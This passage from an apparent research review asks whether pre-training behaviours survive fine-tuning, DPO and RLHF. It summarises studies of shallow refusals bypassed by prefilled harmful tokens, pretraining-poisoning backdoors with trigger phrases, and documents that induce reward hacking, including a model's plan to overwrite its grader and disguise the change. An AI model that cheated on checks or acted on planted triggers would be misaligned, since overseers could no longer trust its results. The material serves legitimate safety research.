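In an earlier study, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) chose which abilities their networks would have. They pre-trained small networks to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so a network could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

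Fine-tuning mostly made a small addition to the networks' existing ability, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. When they deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the network went back to counting a's, and a probe could still read the number of a's from its internal activity. The probe recovered the old count less well when the learning rate was higher and pre-training had included very few examples of counting b's. Fine-tuning can therefore damage an old ability, though it rarely did so in these experiments.

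They also tested whether a model relearns a lost ability faster than a model that never had it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. After one version of this training, an automated classifier found twists in 12% of a model's stories. A comparison model that had never seen stories with twists also scored 12%, so the fine-tuned model appeared to have lost the ability. When they trained both models to write twists, the fine-tuned one reached 56% after 30 steps and 69% after 300, while the comparison model reached 31% and 44%.

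None of this training used human preferences or a KL penalty. Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty may explain why DPO made small changes across the whole network while Jain's group found wrappers concentrated in a few neurons.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A bypass can also affect only one part of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models on 330 harmful requests. The chat version of Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

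For a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$, the probability splits into two factors:

$$\pi(h|x) = \pi(h_1|x) \times \pi(h_{>1}|x, h_1)$$

The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its opening token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. If these are 0.5 and 0.8 in the base model, the whole answer has a probability of 40%. If fine-tuning cuts the probability of the opening to 0.0001, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.008%, even if the rest is still as likely as before once the model has begun the answer.

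Real training came close to this. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The chat version of Llama gave almost no harmful answers when it wrote the whole reply. When the reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of the completions were harmful, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

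The base models could already continue a refusal once it had been started. When Qi and colleagues began the Llama base model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Post-training could therefore make the model look safe by teaching it little more than how to start a refusal.

Part of the reason is the sampling problem described earlier. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer for the reward model to penalise. More recent work also attributes it to the training updates. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO all give stronger updates to early tokens, because those tokens influence every later prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar concentration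 of updates on early tokens for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, because the base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, which leaves little to learn at later positions.

Qi and colleagues then trained Llama on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its other abilities. When the model's answer already began with 40 harmful tokens, the rate of harmful completions fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, with little loss of general quality. Meta had already put this model through full post-training, but a few hundred examples of a situation that post-training had missed made a large difference. This supports step 3's call for better feedback much more than it supports collecting more of the same labels, which would have contained few or no such examples.

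### The pull of the pre-training data

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, claim that tuned models tend to move back toward their pre-trained behaviour under further training, a property they call elasticity. In their theoretical argument, they treat a language model as a program for compressing text. If the model gives the next token a probability of $p$, an ideal code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to store it, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Training a model to predict better is therefore the same as training it to compress better.

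Suppose a model of limited size has to compress a huge pre-training dataset $D_1$ and a small alignment dataset $D_2$. The best overall compression gives each pattern a weight in proportion to how much data contains it, so $D_1$ dominates. Now add a still smaller dataset $D_3$, which stands for later fine-tuning. The model compresses both of the older datasets a little worse, but the loss is not shared equally. Under the theorem's assumptions,

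$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

where a higher $\gamma_i$ means worse compression of $D_i$, and $\Theta$ means "proportional to, within constant factors". If the pre-training dataset is 100,000 times the size of the alignment dataset, compression of the alignment data worsens roughly 100,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the stiff spring hardly stretches and the weak one gives way.

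A serious weakness of the theorem as an account of real training is that it describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. The latest data can have an influence out of proportion to its size, as InstructGPT's tuning data did. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation.

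Ji and colleagues saved three snapshots of a model during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones and later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones. Training later snapshots on earlier ones' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Some gaps were substantial (0.159 against 0.202) and others negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). They take this as evidence that models resist alignment, but the loss might also be lower because the earlier snapshots wrote more predictable answers.

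In a second set of experiments, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had received more good examples started the second stage with better scores but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the model approaching its pre-trained behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pre-training (TinyLlama at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). These results fit a pull toward pre-trained behaviour, but the later examples also trained the models directly to behave badly, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the pull.

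A model that has gone back to its old behaviour still differs from one that was never tuned. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that models whose behaviour scores have returned to the base model's level still give the original tuning data a higher probability than the base model does. Those that received more of the original tuning also relearn the good behaviour faster. Evidently, good behaviour can also leave traces in the weights that a pull toward the pre-trained distribution does not explain.

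### Changes that go deeper

Some recent results indicate that post-training makes more than superficial changes to a network. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that divides a network's internal activity into regions. In the tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless prompts fell almost entirely into separate regions at some layers. The base models did not separate them at any layer. The base models may still represent harmfulness in a way that the method misses, but tuning clearly reorganised how the models process these prompts.

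Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that fine-tuning reorganises the part of the network that produces harmful answers. They identified weights that support such answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. Setting these weights to zero, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion), sharply reduced harmful answers and left most other abilities intact. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Weights identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech.

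The same procedure removed harmful answers far less cleanly in base models. Orgad and colleagues tracked the change across training in OLMo-3-7B, which has published snapshots from every stage. After supervised fine-tuning, removing weights mostly affected whether the model refused. The researchers could impair its ability to write harmful answers separately from its tendency to refuse only from the DPO stage onward. They acknowledge that extra training of any kind might contribute, though a Mistral model tuned to follow instructions without explicit safety training did not show the effect.

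DPO therefore seems to do more than bypass existing mechanisms. It can concentrate the weights that are critical for a harmful behaviour into a small, separable set, while leaving the behaviour possible. Even after those weights were set to zero, further training on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour. This also weakens the relearning test in the study by Jain and colleagues, because fast relearning may show only that the model has kept the relevant knowledge.

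Newer training methods are designed to change more than the opening of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged training lowered the probability of unsafe text about three times as much as standard DPO. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes safety training for models that reason before answering. The trained model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts, but remains low on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to assess the conversation before making a decision. Most of the change is in the assessment, and the tuned and untuned models converge again after the decision.

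All three methods measure changes in output probabilities, which cannot show whether the mechanisms behind the old behaviour remain in the network. A model may suppress every token of a harmful answer while keeping everything it needs to write one, much as GPT-2 did with toxic text. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closer to removing these mechanisms by training the model to erase internal representations as part of preference training.

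### Whether surviving machinery gets used

If the machinery for a behaviour remains after tuning, the behaviour could return, but this does not show that it occurs in use. The evidence that GPT-2 still wrote some toxic text after DPO is its toxicity score of 0.208. The unchanged value vectors are not evidence of this, because they would have looked the same if the score had been close to zero.

How often a behaviour occurs depends on how often something activates the mechanism that produces it. Suppose a model opens one reply in 100,000 with the start of a harmful answer and continues it half the time. It then gives a harmful answer once in 200,000 replies, but an experimenter who supplies the opening would see one in half of all replies. The experimenter's figure measures how vulnerable the model is once a reply has begun that way, which may almost never happen in ordinary use.

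However, ordinary developers may sometimes disturb the bypass by accident. The risk varies greatly between models and depends on how the later training is done. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on the harmless task of summarising conversations. The share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B answered rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's share hardly changed, from 1.8% to 2.0%. When the fine-tuning penalised changes to the first few tokens of a reply, Llama's share rose only to 3.2%.

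It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to deceit, because toxic words are easy to locate and refusals have recognisable openings, whereas a lie may begin exactly like an honest answer. Different kinds of harmful behaviour can also depend on different weights. Orgad and colleagues also studied models that become broadly malicious after training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice. Removing a small set of weights before the narrow training reduced this effect, but removing the weights behind harmful answers to users' requests did not.

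## Experiments that vary the early training data and keep later training the same

A finished model's bad behaviour could come from any stage of its training. To isolate the effect of the early stage, researchers can train two models on different early text, give both the same later training and then compare them. If all the bad behaviour came from later training, the two models should behave alike, apart from chance differences between runs.

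Suppose one base model picks a deceptive action in 40% of test cases, and a second, which read different text, does so in 20%. After identical tuning, the rates are 15% and 10%. The share of the early text's effect that survived is the gap after tuning divided by the gap before it:

$$s = \frac{15\% - 10\%}{40\% - 20\%} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The comparison can't explain the 10% that both finished models still show, which might come from text both were trained on or from the tuning itself. The remaining gap between the models need not be left over from earlier behaviour, because early text can also change what a model learns from the same tuning.

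### Text about good and bad AI systems

The internet contains many stories and papers about AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on such text makes it more likely to act the same way when someone tells it that it is an AI. They call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against what the developers intend.

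The experiment compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model was trained on unfiltered text. A second model was trained on text from which documents about AI or about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000 had been filtered out. The filter flagged about 9% of the pre-training documents, which were replaced by repeating other documents.

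Two further models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the data (5 billion tokens in pre-training and 500 million in midtraining). In these documents, an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and explains why it rejected the alternative. The AI chooses the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI has to design its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

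Finally, every model went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO. These are the rates of misaligned answers on the questions that had matching documents:

| Early training text | Base model | After tuning, told it is an AI assistant | After tuning, told it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
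| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Extra alignment text throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Extra misalignment text throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Extra misalignment text in midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Extra misalignment text after midtraining only | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra alignment text gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. About two-thirds of the gap between the two base models remained after later training. The two models' rates differed almost as much on the textbook questions, at 7% and 31%.

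The filtered model is a better guide to ordinary pre-training, because the text removed from its training data was real internet text. Without that text, the base model gave misaligned answers 31% of the time instead of 45%. After tuning, the gap was between 4 and 10 points depending on the system prompt, so 30% to 70% of it remained. However, the filter removed text about AI and left in most of what people have written while lying, manipulating or cheating. The experiment therefore tests whether models take on behaviour they have seen described in AI systems, which is narrower than the claim about human deceit.

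Even this smaller gap may be partly an artefact of answer order. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would score 50%. The order influenced the unfiltered model most, which pulls its score toward 50% whatever it has learned about AI. The results of adding misalignment text late are harder to dismiss as an artefact, since those base models chose the misaligned action at least two-thirds of the time.

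The strangest results came from the model whose training data included misalignment text throughout. Before tuning, it gave slightly more misaligned answers than the unfiltered model. After tuning, it gave far fewer under every system prompt, including 21% against 34% in the last column. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But the model's misaligned answers had already fallen sharply within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents had not changed. They found no obvious fault in their set-up to explain this. They trained one model per mixture, at an estimated $35,000 each, so chance could also have played a part.

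The harm from misalignment text lasted through tuning when the text was added only late in training. One model trained on it only during midtraining, and another only in a final round of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After tuning, both gave misaligned answers 42% to 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The midtraining-only model was twice as misaligned as the model that trained on misalignment text throughout, despite seeing less than a tenth as much of it. Under this system prompt, about a third to two-fifths of the harm from late misalignment text survived tuning, while at least half of the benefit from alignment text did, regardless of when that text was added.

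The tuning did little to oppose the behaviour the questions tested, because its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic text and dangerous requests, while the questions concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Tice and colleagues attribute a small rise in misaligned answers to this mismatch. Without a system prompt, the model with extra alignment text went from 9% misaligned answers before tuning to 13% after. Tuning that targeted deception directly might have removed much more of the early text's effect.

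The questions also measure which action a model predicts for an AI assistant, and none requires the model to deceive anyone. On a separate personality test, tuning removed most of the differences between the models in traits such as Machiavellianism.

### The same documents in a larger reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests how the same documents affect more realistic behaviour. The researchers began with a pre-trained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the alignment documents, or about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misalignment documents. They skipped this step for a third copy.

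All three copies then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or obscured the effect of the documents. The finished models did about equally well on science and programming tests.

As expected, the model trained on alignment documents behaved best of the three on the questions from Tice and colleagues, and the model trained on misalignment documents behaved worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models gave many more aligned answers. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions.

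The difference between the models trained on alignment documents and those trained on misalignment documents largely disappeared in ordinary conversation. One chat test used real ChatGPT conversations, chosen because they tend to provoke deceptive replies, and a second model checked the tested model's reasoning for deception. The two groups did about equally well on this and most of the other chat tests, with two exceptions. The models trained on alignment documents behaved better in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while those trained on misalignment documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

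Both of these models did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about alignment failures may make the subject more salient to a model, however the stories end. Reinforcement learning could then need fewer samples to teach good behaviour.

The agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in several steps, measured whether the models secretly broke rules and whether they cheated on programming problems that have no honest solution. The three models' average results on these tests did not differ significantly.

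These results are evidence against the view that bad behaviour persists broadly, especially since the models had no safety training to counteract the misalignment documents. The test with real conversations comes closer to measuring deliberate bad behaviour in everyday use than anything in the earlier study, and the kind of document made little difference to its results. It is unclear, though, whether reasoning training erased a broad effect or the documents never had one. OpenAI adds that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests, which would hide bad behaviour.

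Other kinds of documents seem to have wider effects. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that training on documents about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, improved behaviour on tests that looked nothing like this material. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents used in midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the effects described in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical account of the Anthropic work, can last through later reinforcement learning.

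### How few contrary examples undo the effect

Baines and colleagues then looked for conditions under which such effects no longer hold. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can either follow a charter (a set of rules based loosely on fairness) or choose the cheapest crew. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

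The researchers next fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later led to different choices, what the models chose depended on their midtraining. Among the largest models, which had 110 billion parameters and 190 million tokens of midtraining, those trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those trained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

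The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite motive. The first group followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second group's preference for the cheapest crew fell to 46%. Changing the fine-tuning mix had a bigger effect than even large changes in the amount of midtraining.

Over 8,000 examples did not change the midtrained motive because they fitted both motives equally well, while 164 examples on which the motives would lead to different behaviour were enough to overturn it. The same problem could arise in RLHF. If an honest model and a deceptive one would give the same answer to most prompts, human judgments of those answers can't favour either model. A few judgments on prompts where the answers differ would be far more useful.

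The reversal was hard to detect by asking questions, because the model trained on the contrary examples answered questions about the charter about as well as the model that still followed it, and endorsed it about as much. The contrary examples also made the model follow the charter less often as doing so became more expensive.

The effect also depended on the method of later training. In a version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34% when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8% when reinforcement learning without written reasoning came next. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew anyway. This resembles OpenAI's result, in that what the model had read was still available to it but had little effect on its behaviour.

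The setting is simple and deliberately artificial, and the researchers ran most conditions only once. A tendency learned from vast amounts of varied human writing may be harder to overturn than one learned from a few hundred million tokens about imaginary ships. The drop to 46% for the profit motive, compared with 13% for the charter, might reflect this, since Baines and colleagues point out that base models probably already favour profit to some degree.

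### Behaviours planted in pre-training data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, asked whether an attacker could publish text on the open web that teaches a model a behaviour during pre-training, and whether that behaviour would survive later tuning. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted to teach the behaviour. They then tuned the models with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, partly on a public dataset of human judgments about which answers are helpful and harmless.

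Three of the four behaviours planted in separate models survived tuning. One made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. After tuning, some models still did this on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, but were indistinguishable from clean models on prompts without it. Another made the model repeat the private text in its prompt when it saw a trigger. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more of this text than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models.

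The third behaviour needed no trigger. The researchers planted a preference for one product over another or a false factual comparison, and the tuned models tended to give the planted answers even when the questions were worded in new ways. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas was smaller than California and invented an area for each.

The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests when a trigger was present, did not measurably survive later training. The trigger still changed the models' replies, often making them incoherent, but the replies were no less safe than those of clean models.

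The behaviour that did not survive was the one that safety tuning directly opposed. The tuning data taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusals apparently carried over to requests that contained the trigger. Nothing in the tuning data discouraged gibberish after a trigger phrase. This fits the results with the trading crews, but Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that their models were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour. They also contrast their result with the "sleeper agents" experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which safety training failed to remove a backdoor that the researchers had planted by fine-tuning after pre-training.

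Only some of the behaviours that survive later training resemble deliberate bad behaviour. A model that writes gibberish after a trigger can evidently do what the user wants, because it does so when the trigger is missing. The model that gives a wrong answer about Texas may simply have learned something false, in which case the error isn't deliberate.

Gibberish, the simplest behaviour, persisted when only 0.001% of the pre-training data (one token in every 100,000) contained it. The effect was about as strong at 0.01% as at 0.1%. The researchers did not test the other three behaviours at these lower percentages.

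In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the result to agents, models that act on a computer as well as write text. They planted a harmful command in 0.1% of the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data using supervised fine-tuning, DPO on human preference data, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

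In the largest model, one kind of trigger, which can occur in ordinary requests, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. For a rarer kind, the figure was 10.5%. Counting any success in 32 attempts makes the behaviour look more frequent than it is. If $p$ is the chance of the command on each attempt and every prompt is equally susceptible, then

$$1 - (1-p)^{32} = 0.927 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.08$$

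so a figure of 92.7% is compatible with the command appearing in only about 8% of attempts. For the rarer trigger, the same calculation gives about 0.3%.

After supervised fine-tuning, the remaining training made almost no difference for the first kind of trigger. The figure was 92.0% before DPO, 91.3% after it and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The poisoned models almost never produced the command without a trigger and did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer would have had little reason to suspect anything.

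Larger models retained more of the planted behaviour. With the same trigger, the final rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar trend only for leaking the prompt. At a dose of 0.0005%, the rarer trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. Collecting more clean data may not dilute such behaviours. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that simpler behaviours need a nearly constant number of planted documents, whatever the size of the dataset.

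These experiments confirm the earlier calculation about triggers that training misses. A behaviour confined to a rare context can survive all of post-training almost unchanged. But the planted command is fixed text tied to a particular cue, whereas lies in ordinary writing have no common wording. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a behaviour that isn't just memorised text would last as well.

### The nearest test of RLHF

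None of these experiments used standard RLHF. Both poisoning studies used human preference data, but through DPO. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, comes closest. (Nathan Hu led this work, and Xinyan Hu was first author of the study of agents.) It used reinforcement learning to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, with scores from a preference model. Preference models can learn from human comparisons or AI-written ones, so this may not have been RLHF in the strict sense.

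| Study | Model size | Stage altered | Later training | Tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Pre-training, midtraining or a short round afterwards | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | Two-option questions about AI behaviour | Benefits of alignment text lasted; harm from misalignment text lasted only when added late |
| OpenAI | About that of o4-mini | Midtraining | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, without safety training | The same questions, plus chat and agentic tests | Differences on the questions, few elsewhere |
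| Baines and colleagues | Up to 110 billion | Midtraining | Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Choices between a charter and profit | Strong effect, which 2% contrary examples overturned |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | Four planted behaviours | Three survived |
| Hu and colleagues (agents) | 0.6 to 4 billion | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | A planted command | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
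| Hu and colleagues (reward hacking) | Claude Haiku, size undisclosed | Extra training on documents after pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning with a preference model | Reward hacking, flattery and tampering with tests | The worst behaviours disappeared; weaker effects partly survived |

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. The researchers wrote one set of documents describing Claude as often doing this and another describing it as never doing so. Both sets discuss the behaviour without demonstrating it. They trained copies of a pre-trained Claude Haiku model on one set or the other, then tested the models with a reasoning scratchpad that was supposedly unmonitored.

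The researchers first applied a minimal form of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of an answer, to see the full effect of the documents. The documents about frequent reward hacking increased every harmful behaviour tested, including deception and telling users what they wanted to hear about politics. In one test, the model saw that it could overwrite the code that graded its programming answers. It tried to do so in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set of documents. In one attempt, its scratchpad contained a plan to add complicated code as cover and then insert a test that always passes. This is the clearest example of deliberate bad behaviour in any of these experiments, because the model wrote down a plan both to cheat and to hide it.

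Realistic post-training removed most of this behaviour. Tampering with the tests fell from an already low 0.09% to zero or a rate the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The increase in deception also disappeared, except after one version of the reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5%, compared with 0.1% in models trained without the documents.

Milder effects were more durable. Reward hacking stayed slightly higher after every kind of post-training, though some of the differences may be noise. Effects on political flattery also remained in most versions, with no clear pattern.

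More of the bad behaviour survived reinforcement learning than supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues think this is because supervised fine-tuning trains the model on answers from other sources, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own outputs. This explanation agrees with the reweighting account of RLHF. They tested the two methods separately and expect that applying both in sequence, as developers usually do, would remove more of the behaviour.

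In another experiment, the researchers first gave the models supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness alone, after which the models rarely reasoned about how to earn reward. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning in a toy environment that rewarded cheating. All the models cheated more, but those trained on documents about Claude's reward hacking reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. The documents had apparently changed what the models learned from the flawed environment, even after their effect on behaviour had seemed to disappear.

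## Which bad behaviour remains after RLHF, and where it came from

Outside such experiments, nobody knows beforehand which bad behaviour a model has picked up from its pre-training text, but researchers can still measure a model's behaviour before and after preference training. One study that did this found that a racial bias in the base model hardly changed, while another found that several kinds of bad behaviour became more common during tuning.

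### Before and after preference training

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, looked for racial bias that models do not state openly. They used a version of an old test in which people hear the same message in two accents and then judge the speakers. The model gets a tweet in African American English, or a version with the same meaning in Standard American English, followed by the words "He is". The researchers then compare the probabilities it gives to various personality traits. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two versions of tweet $i$, the association score for a trait $t$ is

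$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t|x_i)}{p(t|y_i)}$$

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English. The researchers measure open bias by naming racial groups in the prompt instead of using the two dialects.

The base version of Llama 3 8B associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. This pattern remained after training with DPO, ORPO or RLOO, which are all preference methods. DPO made a typical trait about 19% more likely after African American English relative to Standard American English, an average score increase of 0.175. But most traits moved by a similar amount (the standard deviation was 0.031), so the same traits stayed at the extremes. With supervised fine-tuning before DPO, the average score change was only 0.053. Associations with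 explicitly named groups changed more easily.

Meta's own tuned version of the model, which had far more post-training, came closest to treating all traits alike, but it associated nearly all of them more with Standard American English. Barnhart and colleagues regard this as a new bias.

The original pattern probably came from pre-training, since the base model already showed it. A 2024 abstract of the study, also titled *Aligning to What?*, explicitly attributes it to pre-training. The abstract says RLHF mostly worsened the biases or left them about the same, while the 2025 paper describes the changes as marginal.

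It isn't surprising that this bias survived, because people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and few of those comparisons would have depended on how the model judges speakers of a dialect. If biased and unbiased answers get the same reward, the reweighting formula predicts no change in the bias. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, and training all the weights might have changed more.

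The bias persisted, but it is not necessarily deliberate. A model can learn prejudiced associations simply because they are common in its training text.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four older models (three sizes of Pythia, and Llama-7B) on five kinds of behaviour. They measured each model before tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, and after PPO or DPO. The tuning used about 100,000 comparisons from the public Anthropic dataset that Barnhart and colleagues also used.

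| Behaviour | Average change after RLHF | When most of the change occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Up 150% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Choosing the true answer to a question | Down 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Revealing private information | Up 12% | PPO or DPO |
| Failing to recognise a wrong action | Down 31% | Both stages |
| Toxic text | No clear change | Slight rise in fine-tuning, then a fall |

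For the stereotype test, Li and colleagues showed each model 1,152 biased statements and asked whether it agreed. The share of yes answers rose from less than 40% before tuning to more than 80% after. Most of the agreement therefore appeared during tuning, though testing only the finished models might have suggested that it came from prejudice in internet text. Li and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with whatever a user says.

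The test may exaggerate this rise, however, because it counts only explicit agreement. A base model that writes something else instead of answering gets the same score as one that rejects the stereotype. GPT-3's vocabulary worksheet shows how easily this can happen. A better comparison would leave out replies that don't answer the question and measure what share of the rest agree with the stereotype.

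Human feedback can introduce the toxicity it is supposed to remove. An automated classifier rated 5.7% of the preferred answers in the dataset as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers therefore taught the models some toxic text. PPO and DPO, which also use the rejected answers, then trained the models to be less toxic.

None of these five tests shows that a behaviour is deliberate. In the privacy test, for example, a user tells the model something, stresses that it is private and then asks for it. If the model reveals the information, it may know that it should not, or it may just be following the latest request.

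### Misalignment that comes back with a cue

Researchers have usually had to create clearly deliberate bad behaviour in a model before they could test whether it survives safety training. In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues, a planted backdoor survived. Deception learned in pre-training could survive in the same way, but the backdoor may have been much more durable than anything a model picks up from ordinary text, because the researchers trained it in deliberately and tied it to a trigger.

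In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied misbehaviour that nobody had deliberately tied to a trigger. Training on insecure code can cause a model to misbehave broadly, which is known as emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers, and asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, including how to make a quick buck.

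After 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers. When the system prompt included an instruction to format answers as a Python string, 0.41% of them were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt.

Far more of the misbehaviour survived when the researchers mixed the good and bad examples in one dataset. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests and 22.3% of the time with the Python format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave harmless answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

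Each set-up resembles a different part of normal training. Pre-training text mixes good and bad material, so a base model could learn to behave badly only in certain contexts, as the recipe model did. Safety training comes later, as the 10,000 chat answers did. After training on those answers, misbehaviour remained in only about one answer in 240, even with the cue. This training was supervised fine-tuning, so RLHF might have left more or less.

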